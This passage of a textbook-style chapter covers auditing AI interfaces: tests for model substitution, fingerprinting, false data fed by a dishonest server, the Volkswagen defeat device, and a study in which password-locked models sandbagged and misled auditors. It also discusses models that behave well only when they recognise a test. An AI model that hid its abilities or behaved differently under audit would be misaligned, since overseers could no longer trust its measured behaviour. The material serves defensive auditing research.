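Monitoring D detects changes in one preference. An auditor may also want to know whether the interface still serves the audited model, since a provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model or by quantizing the weights (storing them less precisely).

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two sets of answers, one from the interface and one from a trusted copy of the model. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. If both sources run the same model, two answers from different sources should be as similar, on average, as two from the same source. With 25 prompts, ten samples per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test detected changes such as quantization with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. In the summer of 2024 it flagged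 11 of 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models.

With log-probabilities, much smaller samples are enough. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the one-letter prompt "x" and asked for one output token with its top log-probabilities. They took ten samples before and ten after a possible change and compared the average log-probability of each token. To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, some with only one step of fine-tuning.

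| Method | Output it uses | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 146 dollars |
| Accuracy on a quiz | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 332 dollars |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | 0.915 | 0.14 dollars |

An AUROC does not give the false-alarm rate, which must be very low when tests are frequent. At 1 per cent per test, hourly checks would produce about 88 false alarms a year for each interface. When the researchers monitored 189 interfaces for over four months, they therefore reported a change only if the difference exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations. They found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers, but none confirmed a change, so it is unclear how many were real.

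Only 23 per cent of the reachable interfaces on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text. It looks for prompts after which two tokens almost tie as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, an unchanged model switches between the two tokens across attempts because of small numerical fluctuations. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. With five such prompts, three samples of each and 50 earlier samples per prompt for comparison, the method's AUROC was 0.90. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 interfaces, the researchers found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different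 one.

Detecting a change requires earlier measurements of the same interface, but a fingerprint can test a claimed identity at first contact if someone has measured the genuine model elsewhere. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100" in four languages. Models have strong and distinctive favourites, so their answers can serve as a fingerprint. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6 per cent. If one interface in 20 were dishonest, about 60 per cent of the interfaces rejected by the full test would be honest, so a rejection is a reason to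 investigate further.

Some fingerprints are designed to stay nearly the same when a model is modified. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models' attention patterns respond when one word in a prompt changes. With 60 pairs of prompts, models that shared an ancestor typically had similarities above 0.98, while unrelated families scored below 0.22. Versions of Llama 2 still scored above 0.98 after fine-tuning on as many as 700 billion tokens. Such a test would not help detect an update, but it could support the firm's claim about the purchasing assistant's base model if the firm gave the auditor access to the attention patterns.

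### Substitution in only some answers

A provider may also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case that uses a kind of residual for text. They run the claimed model themselves, which requires its weights, and calculate how surprising each token of an answer is to that model. From this they subtract the surprise that the model would expect on average. For a whole answer, they calculate

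z = Σ(s_t − H_t)/√(Σ σ_t²)

where s_t is the surprise at token t, H_t its expected value and σ_t² its variance. They then adjust one temperature for the whole batch so that the scores centre on zero, and count the answers with a z above 3.

In tests on 26 honest interfaces, with 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When another company's model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the test almost always detected it. The test detected an earlier release of the same model less often, at rates from 0 to 69 per cent, depending on who served it and how long the answers were.

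The history of a conversation can also mislead these tests. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a model that takes over a conversation from another imitates the earlier model's style, which makes the substitution harder to notice. A long conversation also changes the answers of a model that has not been replaced. In fresh conversations, Google's Gemma gave 3 as its "random digit" 94 per cent of the time, but late in long ones it gave 7 in 77 per cent of cases. When Tian compared answers from long conversations with references from fresh ones, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected each of nine unreplaced models 55 to 100 per cent of the time. Bruckner's error rates also come from fresh conversations, so they would not apply to long ones.

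This is the problem of the hidden state again. Tian addresses it by sending the same conversation to the official model several times and ranking the suspect answer among the results. If the interface is serving the official model, every rank is equally likely. With four reference answers, a single turn can detect at most 25 per cent of substitutions at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so the test combines several turns. After four turns and 16 reference calls, it detected 81 per cent of substitutions with a false-alarm rate of 5.6 per cent.

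### False alarms from harmless changes

An interface can give different outputs without any change to the weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice leaves 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Different chips and serving programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Prompts chosen for their near-ties are especially sensitive to rounding.

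Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on six serving programs with the same weights, prompts, settings and type of chip. One model's score on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 61.9 to 78.5 per cent. Without one of the programs, the range was about five percentage points. The researchers traced such differences partly to numerical effects and partly to the programs' default settings, which a user can correct. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also reports that running the same model on different serving software can cause false results in Gao and colleagues' test.

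One remedy is to compare the interface with several acceptable versions of the model and raise an alarm only if it differs from all of them. Gao and colleagues used two versions with different numerical precision. Mei and colleagues used 16 to 19, with various temperatures, precisions and penalties for repeating words. When they left out the penalties, the false-alarm rate on the developer's own interface rose from 3.5 to 26.9 per cent. But a broader definition of "acceptable" makes real substitutions harder to detect. With the same set of versions, Mei and colleagues' adaptation of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10 per cent substitution in the main settings where they tried it.

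A change in serving software may also matter to the audit. In Pape and colleagues' experiments, the share of harmful prompts that got past one model's safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points between serving programs. After an alarm, the auditor of the purchasing assistant should therefore ask the firm what changed and repeat the measurements behind the audit's conclusions, even if the firm can show that the weights are the same.

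## When the model or its owner distorts the measurements

The methods in the earlier sections assume that nobody has tampered with the thermometers and that the room behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Both assumptions can fail in an audit of an AI model. The firm that owns the purchasing assistant might return logits from a different model, which would make the readings false. Or the readings might be accurate, but the assistant treats suppliers equally during the audit and favours Arden the rest of the time. Checking the data more carefully can expose false readings, but it doesn't help with a system that behaves differently under test.

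### How many false sensors an engineer can tolerate

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied false readings in linear systems. One of the cases behind their work was an attack in 2000 on a sewage system in Queensland, Australia, which flooded a hotel's grounds, a park and a river with a million litres of sewage. They suppose that an attacker controls some of a system's sensors, and write the readings as

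y(t) = C x(t) + w(t)

Each entry of w is zero if its sensor is intact, and can be any number at any time if the attacker controls that sensor. The engineer knows the system's equations and knows that the attacker controls at most q sensors, but not which ones. The attacker is assumed to control the same sensors throughout. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) defends this assumption because taking over a sensor takes time, so an attacker who has done it will probably keep the sensor.

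Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, show that an engineer can always recover the state despite q false sensors if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2q sensors are removed.

The factor of two arises because the engineer has to rule out every rival explanation. Suppose two states, A and B, differ in a way that affects only 2q sensors. If the true state is A, an attacker can make q of those sensors report what they would report in B. The readings then fit A if those q sensors are false, and they fit B equally well if the other q are false. Conversely, if all the readings fit each of two states with at most q false sensors, then all but at most 2q of the sensors agree with both states, so those remaining sensors alone do not make the system observable.

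Suppose the heated room has five thermometers, three in the air and two in the wall. By the rank test, any one of them is enough to recover both temperatures, so the room stays observable after the engineer removes any four. The engineer can therefore tolerate two false sensors.

In the cold-wall case, the air is at 18 °C, the wall at 10 °C and the heater at 3 kilowatts. An attacker takes over both wall thermometers and makes them read 15 °C. No other sensor measures the wall directly, so comparing the wall thermometers would not reveal the attack. But the three air thermometers show the air cooling at 5 °C an hour, and a wall at 15 °C would keep the air steady. If the wall were at 15 °C, all three air thermometers would have to be wrong. The engineer has assumed that at most two sensors are false, so the wall must be at 10 °C. If the attacker also made one air thermometer show a steady 18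 °C, three of the five sensors would support the wrong answer.

According to Fawzi and colleagues, the engineer can tolerate at most p/2 − 1 false sensors out of p, rounded up. Almost all linear systems reach this limit, but the exceptions can fall far short of it. If the air and the wall exchanged no heat, the air thermometers would give no information about the wall, and the engineer could not tolerate even one false reading from the same five sensors. If one wall thermometer read 10 °C and the other 15 °C, the engineer would know that something was wrong but not which thermometer to believe.

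The theorem also assumes that intact sensors are perfectly accurate. In the insulated room from the observability section, the condition still holds. But an hour of readings from three air thermometers would determine the wall temperature only to within about 6 °C, which is too imprecise to expose a false reading of 15 °C.

### Attacks that resemble normal operation

An auditor might only want to know whether someone has tampered with the data, without recovering the true state. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) show in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that even detecting tampering can be impossible. They call an attack undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings in normal operation from a different starting state.

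Suppose the room has one air thermometer, which an attacker controls. The wall starts at 10 °C, so the air cools to a low of about 14.7 °C after two and a half hours. The attacker calculates this fall in advance and adds it back to the reading, which stays at 18 °C. An unaltered thermometer would give the same reading if the wall had started at 15 °C. The engineer's residuals are therefore zero, and the engineer confidently estimates that the wall started at 15 °C instead of 10 °C.

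The engineer could, for example, secretly raise the heater power by 1 kilowatt for ten minutes. This would expose an attacker who was replaying an old recording, because the recording would not contain the response to the extra heat. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls such hidden signals the standard answer to undetectable false data, and notes that the monitor must control an input to use them. But the test would not expose the calculated attack. In a linear system, the effect of the extra heat adds to everything else, so it appears in the falsified reading at the right time and in the right size. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove in general that a secret signal does not affect whether undetectable attacks exist, and that an attacker can design them without knowing the signal.

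Their attacker knows the system's equations and its full state, which few real attackers do. A language model is also not linear, so a false signal prepared in advance would not fit an unexpected prompt. But a dishonest server receives every prompt before it answers, so it does not need to prepare the signal in advance.

### When one server supplies every signal

The assistant's auditor receives text, logits and activations from two layers. The firm's server produces all these signals, so whoever controls the server controls all of them. The auditor therefore can't rely on the activations to expose false logits in the way the air thermometers exposed the false wall thermometers. The limit on false sensors is useful only if an attacker has to take over each sensor separately. For the purpose of that limit, the auditor has one sensor and can tolerate no false ones.

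Suppose the firm keeps a second version of the assistant, fine-tuned without any preference for Arden, and connects the auditor to that one. The text follows from the logits, the logits follow from the activations, and the vocabulary, vector lengths and last layer all match the declared base model. The signals pass every consistency check because they come from a real model, but customers use a different one. No estimator can make the signals independent after they have left the server. Consistency checks are still worth running, since they would probably catch someone who altered a few numbers by hand.

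The auditor needs at least one source of data that the firm either does not control or cannot distinguish from ordinary traffic. For example, the auditor could use the assistant through an ordinary customer's account and compare its text with the audit server's, using the previous section's tests for model substitution. If the auditor ran the weights on its own computers, it would not have to trust the server, and would only need to check whether customers receive the same weights.

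### Verifying what the server computed

In attested computation, a special processor holds a private signing key. When it loads a program and a set of weights, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. It then signs a statement that links the hash to each input and output, and the auditor checks the signature with a public key from the chip's manufacturer. If the chip is secure, the auditor knows that this program, with these weights, produced these logits or activations. To confirm that customers use the same model, the auditor would also need signed statements from the service they use. The signature does not show whether the program distorts the measurements, so somebody still has to inspect the program's code.

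In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) consider an auditor who lacks the resources to grade enough answers alone and does not trust the owner's grades.

Suppose the firm claims that its assistant recommends Arden in 50 per cent of requests of a certain kind, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a true rate of 51 per cent. Working alone, the auditor would have to grade about 27,000 answers to keep the risk of error at 5 per cent in either direction. In the simplest version of the interactive method, the auditor draws a sample of, say, 100,000 requests, and the firm returns a grade for every answer. The auditor checks that the grades average 50 per cent and then regrades 300 answers chosen at random. If the true rate is 51 per cent, the firm must have falsified about 1,000 grades to reach its claimed average, and the auditor has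 a 95 per cent chance of regrading at least one of them.

To detect a gap of g, the auditor needs to grade on the order of 1/g answers instead of 1/g², and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better. The auditor usually still has to collect about 1/g² requests. If both parties can generate requests from a shared random seed, the auditor needs only about 1/g, but the result then applies to artificial requests. If the two parties' honest grades differ by κ on average, the usable gap shrinks to g − 2κ, so disagreement on half a per cent of answers would make a one-percentage-point gap unverifiable by this method.

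The guarantee covers averages, so rare triggers can escape it, as they can escape ordinary random testing. It also assumes that the model stays the same and that the auditor's checks reach that model. Attested computation could support these assumptions. The two remedies therefore work well together, because signed outputs establish where each answer came from and random checks reduce the number of answers the auditor has to grade.

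### A car that behaved differently in the laboratory

Neither remedy would detect a model that behaves well only during audits, because the readings taken during the audit are accurate. Car regulators faced this problem with Volkswagen's diesel engines.

US regulators test a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a published speed profile. The main US city test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. Publishing the conditions makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like.

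Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the laboratory test. The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies those two as Volkswagens. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

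| Emission control | Laboratory, grams per kilometre | Road, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times |
| Urea injected into the exhaust | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times |

The trap-equipped car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less. A scan of each car's electronics also found no faults.

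The results depended on the route. The urea-equipped car stayed below the limit on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control, so a road test done only in those conditions would have missed the problem. The third car, from another manufacturer, met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars, and their measurements alone could not show whether the Volkswagens' high emissions were deliberate.

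In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, software that turned on full emission controls only during tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. A week after the accusation, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks.

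### What the engine software contained

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained the difference by examining the engine control unit's software. The software compared the distance the car had covered over time with stored profiles of official tests. It stayed in its test settings until the measurements ruled out a test, and then switched to settings with weaker emission control. The recognition did not have to be very accurate, because a car whose ordinary driving was classified as a test only ran cleaner than necessary.

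The researchers then wrote a program to search for the same mechanism in 926 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 247 of these, they confirmed that the test detection affected exhaust recirculation, one of the main ways to reduce nitrogen oxides.

Access to internals settled a question that exhaust measurements could not, but the researchers also had a lot of prior knowledge. They used technical documents that described each block of the software. The documents came from the control unit's manufacturer, Bosch, and had reached the public through car-tuning enthusiasts. Some labels were still unhelpful, such as "acoustic condition", which suggests a link to engine noise but was the name of the variable that recorded whether a test was in progress.

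The search program also could find only devices that compared the car's driving with stored profiles. In a Fiat model, the researchers found by hand a much simpler mechanism that the program would have missed. It used only a timer, and reduced one emission control 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test.

An auditor with a language model's weights has no such documents. Engine software contains explicit conditions that an analyst can trace, while any recognition of tests in a language model would be spread over unlabelled activations. The road measurements are easier to adapt to language models, because an auditor can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

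### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can recognize a language model that hides its abilities. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a kind of password. The other team had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how many there were.

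In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 and could also train the models. The percentages below are the auditors' estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
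| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, both worse than the average result of tossing a coin. The exact percentages they gave mean little, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for a sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent for a harmless one, and the auditors probably exaggerated to meet these thresholds.

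In phase one, the auditors relied mainly on text. Both sandbagging models had learned to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. The auditors even reported that Cedar was the only model they were confident in deploying. Changing the prompt raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbagging models, and nobody found a principled way to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

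The probes did better, giving Cedar high deception scores on many tests. Later analysis showed that these scores fell when the researchers supplied the password. But the probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, habits the other team had added to cause false alarms. Maple's scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set. On Oak, the probes did not distinguish sandbagging from honest effort. The auditors could not tell during the game which of these signals to trust, and they gave the probes little weight.

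### One correct demonstration

Training was more effective. For each test, the auditors took one correct solution by a stronger model and trained the suspected model on it repeatedly. A model learns little about a subject from one example, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the ability. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it did with its password, which is how the auditors caught it in phase two. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

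Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly perfect scores after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. Oak's 35-point gain also overstated its sandbagging, since its password raised its score by only 13 points.

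Training on one demonstration is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Removing it is enough for some audits. If an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, the model's score after training matters more than whether it was hiding the ability. The training examples need to come from the test the auditor is using. Training on a different test helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not with selective sandbagging. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either kind of sandbagging.

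### Hiding by design and by accident

These poor results may be partly due to the game being unusually hard. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that models trained directly to hide their abilities may be harder to detect than models that start to do so by accident. A model that chooses to do badly may reveal this in its chain of thought, but these models had no need to reason about it. The other team had also designed its models to defeat the auditors' methods.

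A practice round supports this reply. In that round, the same team made only a token effort to hide the behaviour. Within 40 person-hours, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading its answers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and did not accuse any of the harmless ones.

But accidental cases could be harder in some ways. Taylor and colleagues note that a little training may bring out the abilities of a password-locked model more readily than those of a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal, which might resist the training. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same base model, so the success of a single demonstration may not generalize.

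### Comparing tests with ordinary use

An auditor who suspects that a model does worse work when it helps with safety research could randomly present half of a set of coding tasks as safety research and the other half as research to make models more capable. Like the Volkswagen measurements, this compares the same system under two sets of conditions. The auditor does not need to know the model's intentions. If the model completed 20 per cent of the tasks under one framing and 10 per cent under the other, the auditor would need about 200 independent tasks under each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

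The same design can show whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The studies of o3 and Mythos Preview described earlier suggest that some models do, and that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Searching the chain of thought for mentions of a test could therefore miss many cases.

The purchasing assistant's auditor has reason to worry about this, because the 400 requests describe two equally suitable suppliers and demand a one-name answer, which few real customers would do. A model that recognized the pattern could treat Arden and Belmont equally only during the audit. To check, the auditor could take real requests from customers' records, with the customers' permission, and change only the suppliers' names. If D is near zero on the artificial requests but clearly positive on the realistic ones, the average from the artificial requests does not describe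 how the assistant behaves in use. The difference could have another cause, such as the length of the requests, so the auditor would next add signs of a test to the realistic requests and change nothing else.

Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized both versions as tests. With access to activations, the auditor could check whether a probe for test awareness scores lower on the realistic requests, though this probe needs calibration as much as the deception probes in the game did. The auditor could also repeat the comparison on conversations from before the firm knew about the audit, if customers, rather than the firm, supply the records.
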